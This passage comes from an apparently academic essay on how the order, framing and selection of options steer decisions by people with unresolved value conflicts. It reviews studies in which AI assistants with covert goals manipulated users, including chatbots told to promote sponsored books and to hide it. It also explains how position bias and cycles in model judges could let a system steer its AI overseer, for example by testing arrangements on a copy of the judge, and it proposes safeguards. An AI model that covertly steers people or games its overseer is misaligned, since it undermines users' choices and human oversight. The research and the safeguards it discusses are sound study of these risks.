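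Nearly all the participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases, and experienced judges might be less easily swayed. But there is some evidence that the order of information within a case influences judges too. Leloup and colleagues describe an experiment by Enescu and Kuhn in which judges watched a mock trial about a road accident and convicted less often when the independent eyewitness, whose testimony helped the defense, spoke last. In a real court, an order effect could also outlast the first decision, since later courts may have to follow that decision. A hospital that treats its earlier decisions as precedents would have the same problem.

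### Whether undecided people are easier to steer

None of this is specific to people with unresolved conflicts. The worry about the official would be more serious if order and wording affected someone who cannot rank her values more than they affected other people.

Demaree-Cotton cites a 1998 review by Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, which reported that framing effects shrink or disappear when people are personally involved or hold strong attitudes, as many do on abortion. Leloup and colleagues similarly conclude that order matters mostly for the hardest judgments. In one of their experiments, 37 students read short stories in which one person hurt or tried to hurt another, and then decided how much punishment the person deserved. The students gave slightly more weight to whichever they read last, the person's intention or the outcome, but the effects were less than a fifth of a point on a scale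 from 0 to 6. In a second experiment, asking first how wrong an action was changed how much punishment people gave, but asking about punishment first did not change their judgments of wrongness. Leloup and colleagues link this difference to the greater ambiguity of decisions about punishment.

In their 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about stability more directly, and 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the principle about killing as a means. The order of the cases affected these philosophers no less than the others, though the experiment might have missed a modest benefit from having a stable opinion. Professors who specialized in ethics seemed, if anything, more susceptible. Of these professors, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the switch case came first and 56% did when it came second, compared with 42% and 52%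 of the other philosophers. This difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the philosophers reported on their own stability and may have been wrong. A better test would ask people the same question in the same form on two occasions, to see how often their answers change for no apparent reason, and then vary the order or wording. Such experiments seem to be rare. Without them, researchers cannot easily tell whether the wording changed someone's answer or the person would have answered differently the next day anyway.

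It is also risky to infer a person's uncertainty from disagreement within a group. In Lanteri and colleagues' experiment, people divided almost evenly over the footbridge case, but the order of the cases did not affect their judgments of it. Order did affect judgments of the switch case, which 94% of those who judged it first approved of. The people who disagreed about the footbridge may each have been quite sure of their answer, while many who approved of the switch may have lacked conviction.

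An official with unresolved value conflicts could be easier to steer even if wording affected her no more than anyone else. Suppose she approves a rule when her support for it is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a favorable description adds five points. The description changes her verdict if her support starts at 48, but not if it starts at 30. Someone with strongly conflicting values may often start near the middle, so changes in wording would reverse her verdicts more often.

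That model assumes she already has a level of support. If she has a preference gap, a small improvement in a rule would not make her prefer it, so a few points from a favorable description might not either. But she would still have to choose, and the wording could influence what she picks. Most of these experiments required an answer, so they cannot separate people whose preferences changed from people who had no preference and used the wording to decide. An experiment that also let participants say they could not rank the options would help tell these two groups apart.

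### Fitting the order to the person

The experiments randomly assigned people to an order or a wording, which is the right way to test for an effect. The average effects do not show how much more influence an agenda-setter could gain by choosing a different arrangement for each person.

In the car experiment, 88% of people said that lying to a friend is worse when the stranger was presented first, compared with 66% when the friend was. If nobody gives that answer only when the friend comes first, choosing an order for each person can't move the figure outside that range. But the results allow up to 12% of people to respond that way. If 12% do, a system that could identify them could get everyone to say that lying to a friend is worse, by presenting the friend first to them and the stranger first to everyone else. Reversing those orders would reduce the figure to 54%. The system could therefore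 shift the figure by 46 percentage points, compared with 22 if everyone is given the same order.

It would be difficult to find out which order works on a particular official, because she can judge a case for the first time only once, so the system could not try both orders on her. It would have to predict her response from her earlier decisions or from those of people like her. McDonald and colleagues report that it is still unclear how personality, ways of thinking or demographic factors affect a person's susceptibility, and whether someone who is sensitive to wording is also sensitive to order. Until researchers know more about these differences, the average effects are a better guide to what a system could do by using one order for everyone than to what it could do by choosing an order for one person from a detailed record of her choices.

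## Studies of machines that arrange choices, and of models as judges

A machine can learn to steer people by arranging a task, even if nobody tells it how. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrated this early on with three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. For each game, they trained a neural network to predict a player's next move, using records of 232 to 770 people playing. They then trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play against the first, because training it on real people would have taken too long. Finally, they had the adversary run the game for new players.

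In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent for each smiley face. The adversary decided before every turn which squares would pay, and tried to get players to choose one square, the target. It had to give each square exactly 25 wins, so it put many of the other square's wins on turns when the player was unlikely to pick it.

In the second game, players pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and knew nothing about the individual player. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

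The third game had ten rounds. In each, the player could give the adversary some of a 20-unit allowance. The experimenters tripled the amount given, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary learned to earn as much as possible, and another learned to leave both sides with equal totals.

| Game | What the adversary could not change | New players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
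| Two squares | Each square's 25 wins | 157 | Players chose the target 70% of the time |
| Common and rare shapes | The number of each shape | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 in a random order |
| Sharing money | The player's allowance and the tripling | 209 (earning), 155 (equal totals) | The first version earned significantly more than one that gave back random shares, and the second left a significantly smaller gap |

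None of the games involved a conflict of values. Only the second relied purely on order, and it produced slips rather than considered choices. In the first, players saw more of one square's wins than the other's, so the adversary could mislead them without making a false statement. In the third, the adversary influenced people by paying them.

The finding more relevant to the hospital official is that the adversary succeeded more often when it could better predict the player. In simulations against the same model of human players, the adversary trained on human play got the target chosen 76% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained on a standard learning algorithm. Both adversaries had the same limits, so the difference came from how well they could predict the player.

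### Assistants with a hidden goal

Later experiments replaced the trained adversary with a chatbot. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people discussed either purchases or emotional problems with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each decision had four options, one good and three harmful. Some assistants had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and the others were told to help the user.

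Compared with people who talked to a helpful assistant, those who talked to a manipulative one had more than five times the odds of rating the promoted option above the good one. If one in ten people did this after talking to the helpful assistant, more than one in three would do it after talking to the manipulative one. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of established psychological tactics did not clearly make it more effective.

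The researchers randomized the order of the four options, so order can't explain the effect. But the assistants could say anything for at least ten turns, and the harmful purchases included a product that did not exist, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lies from that of slanted but accurate advice. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and the researchers had decided in advance which option was best, which nobody can do for an official whose conflict is unresolved.

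Changing only the reasons an AI gives is a more restricted form of influence. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested this on four tasks, such as judging whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw an AI's recommendation and a breakdown of how much each fact about the case had counted towards it. Li and Yin trained a model of how people respond to these breakdowns, using 42 to 80 people per task, then searched for the breakdown most likely to produce the decision they wanted. In the income task, they wanted people to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not.

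The AI's recommendations stayed the same, and each altered breakdown still had to support the recommendation shown with it. People who saw the altered versions made significantly less fair decisions and generally noticed nothing odd. When Li and Yin altered the breakdowns to help people instead, decisions improved in most of the tasks.

The altered breakdowns were false statements about the AI, because they no longer described how it had reached its recommendation, even though the change looks like selective emphasis. A hospital system limited to true statements could not alter its breakdowns this way, but it could still choose which of its real reasons to mention first. The experiment did not measure the effect of that choice.

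*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements. In one condition, the model had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had a covert goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read one-sided cards about the same topics.

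On policy and investments, both versions of the model influenced people significantly more than the cards did on three of four measures. On health, only the version told to manipulate changed more people's minds than the cards did, and the restrained version strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30% of its responses when told to and in 9% when not, but the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects.

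A model with a covert goal can thus influence people without being instructed to deceive them. It is harder to say how much of this influence was manipulation. A model can answer objections in a conversation but not through a set of cards, so some of the difference between the two may have come from ordinary argument.

The evaluation also provides little evidence about agendas. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative tactics, none of which concerns the order or selection of options, and they treat nudging as distinct from manipulation. A model could therefore slant every list of options it writes without using any of the eight tactics.

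*The Illusion of Choice* reports larger effects from a combined attack. The researchers planted false sources for a chatbot to retrieve and told it to reframe what it found. Decision accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for AI agents. Because the researchers used both manipulations together, these figures don't isolate the effect of reframing.

### Placement compared with persuasion

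Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to separating arrangement from persuasion. They had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored" at random, so people unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

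| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| First in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By the same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

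The last column gives the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

Putting a book first in the chatbot's list made it about seven percentage points more likely to be chosen than by chance, and telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. Very little of this came from made-up claims, which were only three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of others. The chatbots more often added caveats to the other books or described them without enthusiasm. Conversations in which they did this more were more likely to end with the choice of a sponsored book.

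Salvi and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure which caused the effect. Embellishment was also 43 percentage points more common for sponsored books, so some of the chatbots' statements were not strictly accurate. Still, the results suggest that how a system describes each option, and at what length, can matter far more than which option comes first. If the hospital's system favored rule A, it could describe A at length and give B two dull sentences and a warning, without stating anything false.

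Position also has little effect in a short list, because people can look at everything on it. Raluca Ursu's 2018 study examined hotel searches on Expedia, which had shown some users hotels in random order. It found that people were more likely to look at a hotel in a higher position, but once they had looked, its position did not make them more likely to book it.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) had people choose films, books and podcasts from sets of 150, which different groups saw in different orders. The order did not significantly change how unusual or varied their choices were. But different orders could still have led people to choose different items that were just as varied.

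These placement results are weak evidence about the voting agendas in the theorems. A reader who ignored the first book in the list could still pick the fifth, whereas an official who compares two rules at a time can't go back to one she has eliminated.

A system can also influence people through which considerations or options it brings up. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who discussed a decision with a chatbot moved towards the considerations it raised. The chatbot had no target choice, but it made different people's choices more alike, by about 0.24 standard deviations with GPT-5.2 and 0.18 with GPT-4o. If a chatbot tends to raise lives saved before consent, officials at many hospitals could shift towards rule A without anyone planning it. On questions with a right answer, the chatbot made people more accurate, so the considerations it raised were often useful.

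In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), people deciding between two paths talked to AI-generated versions of their future selves. Many took up a third option that the avatars introduced. Participants who met any avatar were more likely to change their decision, and the effect was strongest when the avatars presented both sides. The participants may well have had conflicting values, but the avatars also spoke for the options they represented, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding an option.

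Economic theory suggests that companies could profit from this kind of influence. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that learns which products look better than they are. The platform can exploit this just by choosing which products to show, and having more products gives it more opportunities to do so. In related research that the economist Martino Banchio describes in an article for Bocconi University, an assistant that doesn't know what its user wants does best by varying the order of its questions and recommendations, because a fixed order fails with some users every time. Anyone checking a deployed assistant for a consistent slant might therefore find none even if it was steering people, so they would have to look at what people ended up choosing.

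### When the overseer is a model

AI models increasingly check the work of other AI models, and researchers know much more about how the arrangement of choices affects the models doing the checking. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, and unlike a person, it won't remember its earlier answers.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a life-or-death vote in which anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless enough other people choose it too. The models read two versions of the vote. One began with the fact that choosing A guarantees survival. In the other, they read that if most people choose A, those who chose B will die, and that if most choose B, everyone will survive. Each model answered each version 20 times.

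| Models | Chose B, first description | Chose B, second description |
|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 4.3% | 68.8% |
| Mistral (3 models) | 0% | 100% |
| GPT (18) | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Claude (14) | 0% | 71.4% |
| Gemini (4) | 0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek (3) | 25.0% | 35.0% |

The difference is more than 64 percentage points, compared with 50 in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The vote also involves something like a conflict of values, because A protects the chooser and B helps protect anyone else who picks B.

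The two descriptions are not quite equivalent, however. The second omits what happens if the vote splits exactly in half, and a reader has to infer from it that choosing A is safe. It could also be sensible for a model to respond to the wording. Choosing B is safe only if many others do, and a description that makes B sound cooperative is a reason to expect more of them to choose it. A model could have kept the same values and changed only its prediction about the other voters.

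The 1,640 answers to each description also provide less evidence than a sample of that size usually would, because Wang and Zhang used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time and tested only one pair of descriptions. The gap is far too large to be chance, but another pair might produce a much smaller one.

*FramingQA* (2026) tests a different kind of framing in law, medicine, finance and robotics. Its questions name either the correct answer or a wrong one, and models give inconsistent answers about the same facts. A question that names the wrong answer can carry a false assumption, so the test is closer to misleading a model than to rearranging its options.

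Models also respond to defaults and highlighting. According to PsyPost, MIT doctoral student Manuel Cherep and colleagues gave AI agents a game designed for people, in which players look for the basket with the most valuable hidden prizes. The agents were far more susceptible than people to misleading suggestions about which basket to take.

### Order effects in model judges

Developers often have a model judge which of two answers is better. A simple way to test such a judge is to swap the order of the answers and ask again. If it picks the answer in the same position both times, its verdict depended on position.

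Swapping the order of the options often changes a model judge's verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose between summaries, and swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers chatbot answers containing advertisements, found an average error rate of 31% across eight judges after a swap. For long answers, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 56% of pairs in one set.

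*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how far 21 judges leaned overall towards the first or second answer. On this measure, the results seem more reassuring. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, the weakest judge was about 19 percentage points away from half, and more capable models generally leaned less. But a judge could score perfectly and still reverse many verdicts when the answers are swapped, if it picked the first answer on half of its inconsistent pairs and the second on the rest.

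An agenda-setter could exploit the reversals only by predicting which way each would go. Some judges' reversals are easy to predict. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments on summaries depended on position. It favored the second summary in 794 of these and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tested on the same material, had almost no consistent lean toward either position.

The direction of a judge's position bias can also change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict depended on position, it favored the first text in 97% of cases for school texts and the second in 97% of cases for student essays. A system that had learned the judge's bias on one task would have steered it the wrong way on the other.

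That is less of an obstacle when the overseer is a model than when it is a person, because a system with access to a copy of the model could try every arrangement of the choices on the copy and submit the one that worked.

Position mattered most when the answers were close in quality. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs of school texts that teachers had rated far apart, but for only 66% of the pairs they had rated close together. Brocai and Becker think researchers make too much of position bias, because a judge that errs only on close pairs can still rank a large set of texts well. Their argument is weaker for a single decision between two options that the overseer finds hard to rank.

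AI agents that shop for people show the same pattern. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent picked the first option in 56% of nearly 15,000 trials, and in about 65% when little else influenced the choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also found strong position biases, which varied between providers and model versions. In *Does Rank Still Matter?* (2026), Wadi and Ma suggest that a product's displayed features may matter more to these agents than its rank, and that the agent's setup affects how much rank matters.

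In research described by Columbia Business School, ChatGPT and Llama chose the first option about 64% of the time, but this bias almost disappeared when the researchers combined answers to many randomized versions of a question. If the combined answers split evenly, they show no preference on the overseer's part, and the choice has to be made another way.

### Cycles in model judges

*ELSPR* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and similar judges rank answers with significant inconsistency, and that trying six different prompts had helped only a little. Most of this inconsistency may not involve the kind of cycle that gives an agenda-setter control. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) counts several patterns as inconsistent, including some with ties.

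Brocai and Becker counted the patterns separately, treating a verdict that reversed after a swap as a tie. None of their six judges produced a measurable share of full cycles. The most common inconsistency, found in 4% to 29% of the groups of three texts, was that a judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred one of A and C.

An agenda-setter could still use those ties. Suppose a judge slightly prefers A to B and B to C, and picks whichever text comes first when two are close. The system shows it B and then A, and it picks B. The system next shows it C and then B, and it picks C. Through steps too small to notice, like those of Tversky's car buyer, the judge has ended with C, although it would choose A over C in either order.

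Neither ability nor careful reasoning reliably prevents inconsistency. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o was more consistent than a much smaller model. But judges became less consistent, though more accurate, when they wrote out their reasoning before comparing two answers.

These judges all rated the quality of text. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites several audits in which small changes to order, wording or labels also altered models' answers to moral and political questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for cycles directly by asking models which of two wrongs is worse, presenting each pair in both orders. It leaves open whether models are more sensitive than people to this sort of change. A model that has to approve rule A or rule B may, like the official, have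 no settled ranking.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have let an AI system choose the agenda for people known to hold conflicting values. Akbulut and colleagues came close by having participants weigh safety against returns, or a supplement's benefits against its side effects. But they did not check whether participants already had a way to weigh these, and their model argued for an option instead of arranging the choice. In the placement conditions run by Salvi and colleagues, the sponsored book always came first, so no system chose an order to suit the reader.

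A two-part experiment could fill the research gap. In the first part, participants would compare rules for spending a real donation, such as helping the most people, the poorest people, or those who had asked for help, without anyone trying to steer them. They would see each pair several times over a few weeks and could say that they were unable to rank it. Adding a small improvement to one rule would help distinguish a preference gap from indifference. The answers would show who had a settled ranking, who had preference gaps, and whose preferences repeatedly formed the same cycle.

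The second part should use a new donation that raises the same conflict, because the earlier questions might have led some people to settle theirs. An AI system would receive one participant's earlier answers and a randomly chosen target rule. It could choose the order and pairing of the rules, and select from descriptions that independent readers had judged equivalent. It could not write anything itself, so any influence would have to come from arrangement.

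| Who sets the agenda | What this group would help to show |
|---|---|
| Chance | How often people reach the target anyway |
| A fixed rule that saves the target for last | What a simple trick achieves without AI |
| An AI without the person's earlier answers | What general knowledge of people adds |
| An AI with those answers, controlling order and pairing | What knowledge of the individual adds |
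| An AI with those answers, controlling only the wording | How much framing can do alone |
| Nobody, because people see all the rules together | Whether comparing rules in pairs changes the choice by itself |

The last group is necessary because comparing options in pairs can change a choice even when nobody slants the pairs. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) argues that people with limited attention can choose a different option, and sometimes a better one, when they compare two at a time instead of all at once. If so, the side-by-side group would not be a neutral standard, and the random agenda should remain the main baseline.

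If 15% of decisions contained a cycle, saving the target for last would raise its share from about 33% to 43%, and researchers would need about 370 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one decision in 136 contained a cycle, they would need more than 100,000 per group. Using the first part to select suitable people would make the groups far smaller. If half of those selected gave a cycle, the target's share would rise by about 33 percentage points, and 30 people per group would be enough.

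Selecting only those people would show how far an AI could steer someone whose conflict is unresolved. To learn whether people with settled rankings are harder to steer, researchers would have to run the experiment on them too. Detecting a ten-point difference between the two effects would take about 2,900 people, well within the range of the largest studies of manipulation.

Some participants should also have a counterpart to the hospital's rule D among their options, to test whether the AI led more people to a plainly worse rule than a random agenda did. Researchers could then reveal the target and ask participants whether they wanted to change their decision. Most of the readers who had chosen a promoted book over a dollar still kept the book after learning about the promotion. As with Plott and Merlob's committees, though, people's satisfaction with their decision would not rule out that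 the agenda had affected it.

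## Safeguards and the case for settling the conflict first

To protect the official, the hospital could have her decide how much weight to give lives, the worst off and consent before the system brings her any rules. It could instead leave the weights undecided and restrict how the system presents choices to her.

If an official settles her value conflict first, the order of the agenda can no longer change her choice. An official who gives lives 60% of the weight and the other two values 20% each will choose rule A whatever order she hears the rules in, even if the system can predict her perfectly. The hospital then has to protect only the decision in which she sets the weights, instead of thousands of later agendas. It can spend months on that decision, publish the result and let patients object before the rule affects any of them. Auditors can also check later decisions against the weights,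 which they cannot do while the conflict is unresolved.

The protection is weak when the totals are close. Under those weights, A scores 7.4 and B scores 7.2. If a slanted summary led her to give A 4 points for consent instead of 6, A's total would fall to 7.0 and B would win, even with the same weights. But the system would have to slant the evidence rather than change the order of questions, which is an improvement because other people can check how many patients are able to consent.

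An official may also have good reasons to leave the conflict open. As Levi argued, she may have no grounds for any particular exchange rate between her values, and weights she fixes in advance will govern cases she has not yet imagined. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of how people would allocate kidneys, found that four participants changed their minds, while reasoning, about whether a fact about a patient mattered. Two changed their minds about patients' dependents when asked for their reasons. Another began to treat weekly working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. If these people had fixed their weights beforehand, they would have committed themselves to views that they gave up once they had to explain them.

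### Reflection can end in different places

Those interviews also point to a difficulty with settling the conflict first, because asking someone about her values can change them. Somebody has to choose which cases the official practices on, whom she hears from and in what order. If the system makes those choices, it sets the agenda for how she settles the conflict, even though settling it was meant to protect her later decisions from agenda manipulation.

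Many philosophers think of a person's true values as the ones she would hold after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts and unlimited time to think. Even then, the order in which she learns the facts can still affect her values if what she hears early changes how she takes what comes later. Suppose she spends a month on the wards with dying patients and then a month with statisticians. She may treat the survival figures as a reason to find more doses, and still refuse to pass over the sickest. If she meets the statisticians first, she may see each dying patient as one case among many. She learns the same facts in either order, and more facts would not necessarily lead her to the same view, since her conflict is about how much the facts should count.

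Letting her choose the method of reflection herself may not settle the matter, because someone torn between saving lives and respecting consent may be just as torn between a method built on calculation and one built on listening to patients. Asking which method she would choose after proper reflection doesn't help, because the answer depends on what counts as proper reflection. Her approval afterwards also proves little, since a course that taught her to care only about survival would probably also lead her to approve of the course.

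Officials may reach similar weights regardless of the order in which they consider the material. The hospital could test this by taking several officials through the same material in different orders. If their weights were similar, the order mattered little. If they disagreed about A, B and C but all put B above D, the hospital could settle that ranking and leave the rest open. An official who then chose exact weights would be making a decision rather than discovering an answer, so she would need the same protection from a slanted agenda as for any other decision.

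Practice alone may not settle her values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had 404 people choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Among the half who answered repeated cases most consistently, the models relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. These people may have been working out what they cared about, but as Keswani and colleagues point out, they may also have been tired and saving effort by looking only at what mattered most to them. The less consistent half showed no clear trend, and many of them kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. So when an official's answers become simple and steady, it is not possible to tell from her choices alone whether she has made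 up her mind or stopped thinking.

### Immunity to agendas and the power of an early push

Settled preferences can also make another kind of influence more dependable. In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) study committees that repeatedly choose a policy and learn about each policy by trying it. They prove that if changing the agenda can never alter a committee's choice, a special-interest group that forces its favored policy through early will never reduce the number of times the committee uses that policy.

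Their introductory example has three periods, which can stand for three years at a hospital run by a committee. A company wants rule A in force for as many years as possible. Left alone, the committee would choose B in the first year and A in the next two. The company can impose A in the first year, but it has to consider what the committee will do afterwards.

| What happens | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Years with A |
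|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company does nothing | B | A | A | 2 |
| It imposes A, and agendas can affect the committee | A | Possibly C | Possibly C | As few as 1 |
| It imposes A, agendas cannot affect the committee, and the committee returns to B | A | B | A | 2 |
| It imposes A, agendas cannot affect the committee, and the committee keeps A | A | A | A or B | 2 or 3 |

If agendas cannot affect the committee, it always has a Condorcet winner. In the first year the winner was B, so B beat C. Trying A teaches the members nothing about B or C, so B still beats C in the second year, and the winner must be A or B. If A wins, the company already has its two years. If B wins, the committee will have tried A and B once each by the third year. It will then know exactly what it would have known without the company, so it will choose A.

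The company has no such guarantee when the committee has no Condorcet winner. In another of Anesi and Yu's examples, three members have preferences that form a cycle, and a group imposes its favorite policy in the first period. Trying the policy changes one member's view just enough for the committee to switch to a safe policy and stay with it. If the group had waited, the committee would have used the group's policy in every period after the first.

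Anesi and Yu call the first kind of committee "prone to special-interest capture", which sounds worse than what they prove. They assume that the interest group can impose a policy and ask only whether doing so can backfire. They do not show that such committees attract more lobbying or end up with worse policies. Cycles do not protect a committee from lobbyists either, because lobbying could still succeed despite the risk of backfiring.

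The result carries over to one person through earlier work that it builds on. *Attention Please!* (Gossner, Steiner and Stewart, 2021) shows that pushing an individual towards an option never reduces the number of times she has chosen it by any later date. In the proof, each option has a shuffled deck of cards, and she turns over one card at each trial. An early push changes when she turns the cards but not their order within each deck.

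The main condition is that whenever she does not choose A, her choice among the other rules does not depend on what she thinks of A. An official who picks the highest-scoring rule each year meets this condition. One who compares rules by counting the values that favor each, and whose preferences form a cycle, may not, so an early push could backfire with her as it can with a committee. Settling her weights would take away the system's power over the order of questions, but it would also assure a company that a free trial of A could never reduce A's total use. This drawback matters only for decisions she makes repeatedly, and it is a poor reason to stay undecided, because with settled weights she can at least see when a trial has gone badly.

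### Showing every option and comparing every pair

If the hospital leaves the conflict open, it can start by showing the official all the rules at once. The agenda led her to D only because she never compared D with B. In a table with a row for each rule and a column for each value, she can see that D is worse than B on every value and cross D out. A, B and C remain, and she can't choose between them from the table alone. This shows her that she has a conflict, which she would have missed if she had been asked about the rules two at a time.

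Drawing attention to an option can still steer a person's choice from a full list. In Gossner and colleagues' main model, a person examines options one at a time, takes the first that seems good enough, and refuses them all if none does. Drawing her attention to one option makes her more likely to choose it, even if it is the worst, because she may stop before she reaches another that she would have accepted. When she cannot refuse them all, extra attention can make her less likely to choose a bad option, since she may eliminate it sooner. The hospital could block this steering by requiring her to examine every rule before she accepts any. It would also have to allow for the possibility, raised earlier, that people with limited attention sometimes choose better between pairs than from a full list.

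She could instead compare every pair of options and use a rule that counts all the verdicts. The Borda count gives an option one point for each value that favors it in each comparison. Copeland's method counts only how many comparisons the option wins.

| Rule | Points against A | Points against B | Points against C | Points against D | Borda total | Copeland wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
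| B | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | **6** | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |

The order of the questions does not affect these totals, provided it does not change her verdicts. D cannot win by either method while B is on the list, because B beats D and does at least as well against every other rule. In the example of the three members choosing a fleet, a vote on the number of planes eliminated the Condorcet winner, which both methods would have found.

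Here, however, Borda's method chooses B, while Copeland's leaves A and B tied, so whoever picks the method has some influence over the result. Both methods also treat the three values as equally important, so an official who adopts either one has settled part of her conflict, perhaps without noticing.

A system that can add rules to the list has even more influence. Without D, the three original rules tie under both methods. Adding a slightly worse copy of any one of them breaks the tie in that rule's favor under Borda's method.

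| Rule added to A, B and C | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Points for the added rule | Borda's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | Three-way tie |
| A worse copy of A | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | A |
| A worse copy of B (rule D) | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | B |
| A worse copy of C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | C |

The official can prevent this if, before she counts, she crosses out any rule that is worse than another on every value. The three-way tie then returns, and it describes her position accurately. A more careful system could offer a copy of B that is slightly better than B on consent and slightly worse on the other two values. The check would not remove that copy. A and B would then get 5 points each and C only 4, so the system would have eliminated C without changing any of her views.

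### Random order and asking again

Drawing the order of the questions by lot prevents anyone from choosing it. If the official has a cycle among A, B and C, each rule then has an equal chance of coming last and winning. The result still depends on the order, and it can still be bad. With all four rules on the list, D wins when C and D come last, in that order, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders. The system must have no part in the draw, or it could repeat the draw until it got a favorable order.

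The official can check whether order affects her decision by making the comparisons twice, in different orders. Suppose she first chooses between B and C, then between the winner and A, and ends with A. A week later, she chooses between A and C, then between the winner and B. If she has a steady ranking, she will reach A again. If she has a steady cycle, she will reach B. These four answers are enough to distinguish a steady ranking from a steady cycle, as long as a different rule comes last the second time. If the results disagree, the hospital can treat the decision as unresolved and use a slower procedure.

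People also change their answers for other reasons. Keswani and colleagues put six of their kidney cases to participants twice in every session. Depending on the case, people departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average. If everyone did so independently at those rates, two answers to the same question would differ between 11% and 32% of the time. Disagreement between answers given in different orders is a sign of an order effect only if it is more common than disagreement between answers given in the same order, so a hospital would have to measure both. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study of kidney choices, used ten sessions, which show how often one person changes her answers much better than two sessions can.

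People changed their answers least when seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other, and more when the facts were evenly split. Those who took more facts into account also changed their answers more. This supports treating a changed answer as a sign of a hard choice. But the researchers also shuffled the facts and swapped the patients' positions on the screen each time, to keep people from recognizing the cases, so some of the changes may have been order effects rather than changes of mind.

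The hospital also has to decide beforehand how to interpret a changed answer. If the latest answer always counts, the system can keep asking until it gets a favorable one. If the official would approve a rule one time in five, a system that could ask five times would get at least one approval about two-thirds of the time. The hospital can prevent this by fixing in advance how many times the system may ask and keeping every answer. The official should then decide for herself whether she has learned something since her first answer, because the system cannot tell learning from noise and may benefit from confusing them.

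### Keeping the agenda away from whoever knows her preferences

Another safeguard is to have someone else set the agenda. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) helps show when this would work. In its model, voters see options one at a time and approve an option only if they find it acceptable and prefer it to all earlier ones. Good early options therefore serve as *anchors* that later ones have to beat.

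Suppose five voters find projects A and B both acceptable, but two prefer A and three prefer B. If each voter sees their favorite first, they approve only that one, and B wins by three approvals to two. If all five see A first, they all approve it, and only the three who prefer B go on to approve B as well, so A wins by five to three.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that the order of presentation can change the result under any method of choosing winners from such approvals, unless the method gives the same result whatever people approve. If approvals affect the result, there must be some situation in which changing one voter's ballot changes the winners. For some preferences that this voter might have, reordering the options is enough to change the ballot in that way.

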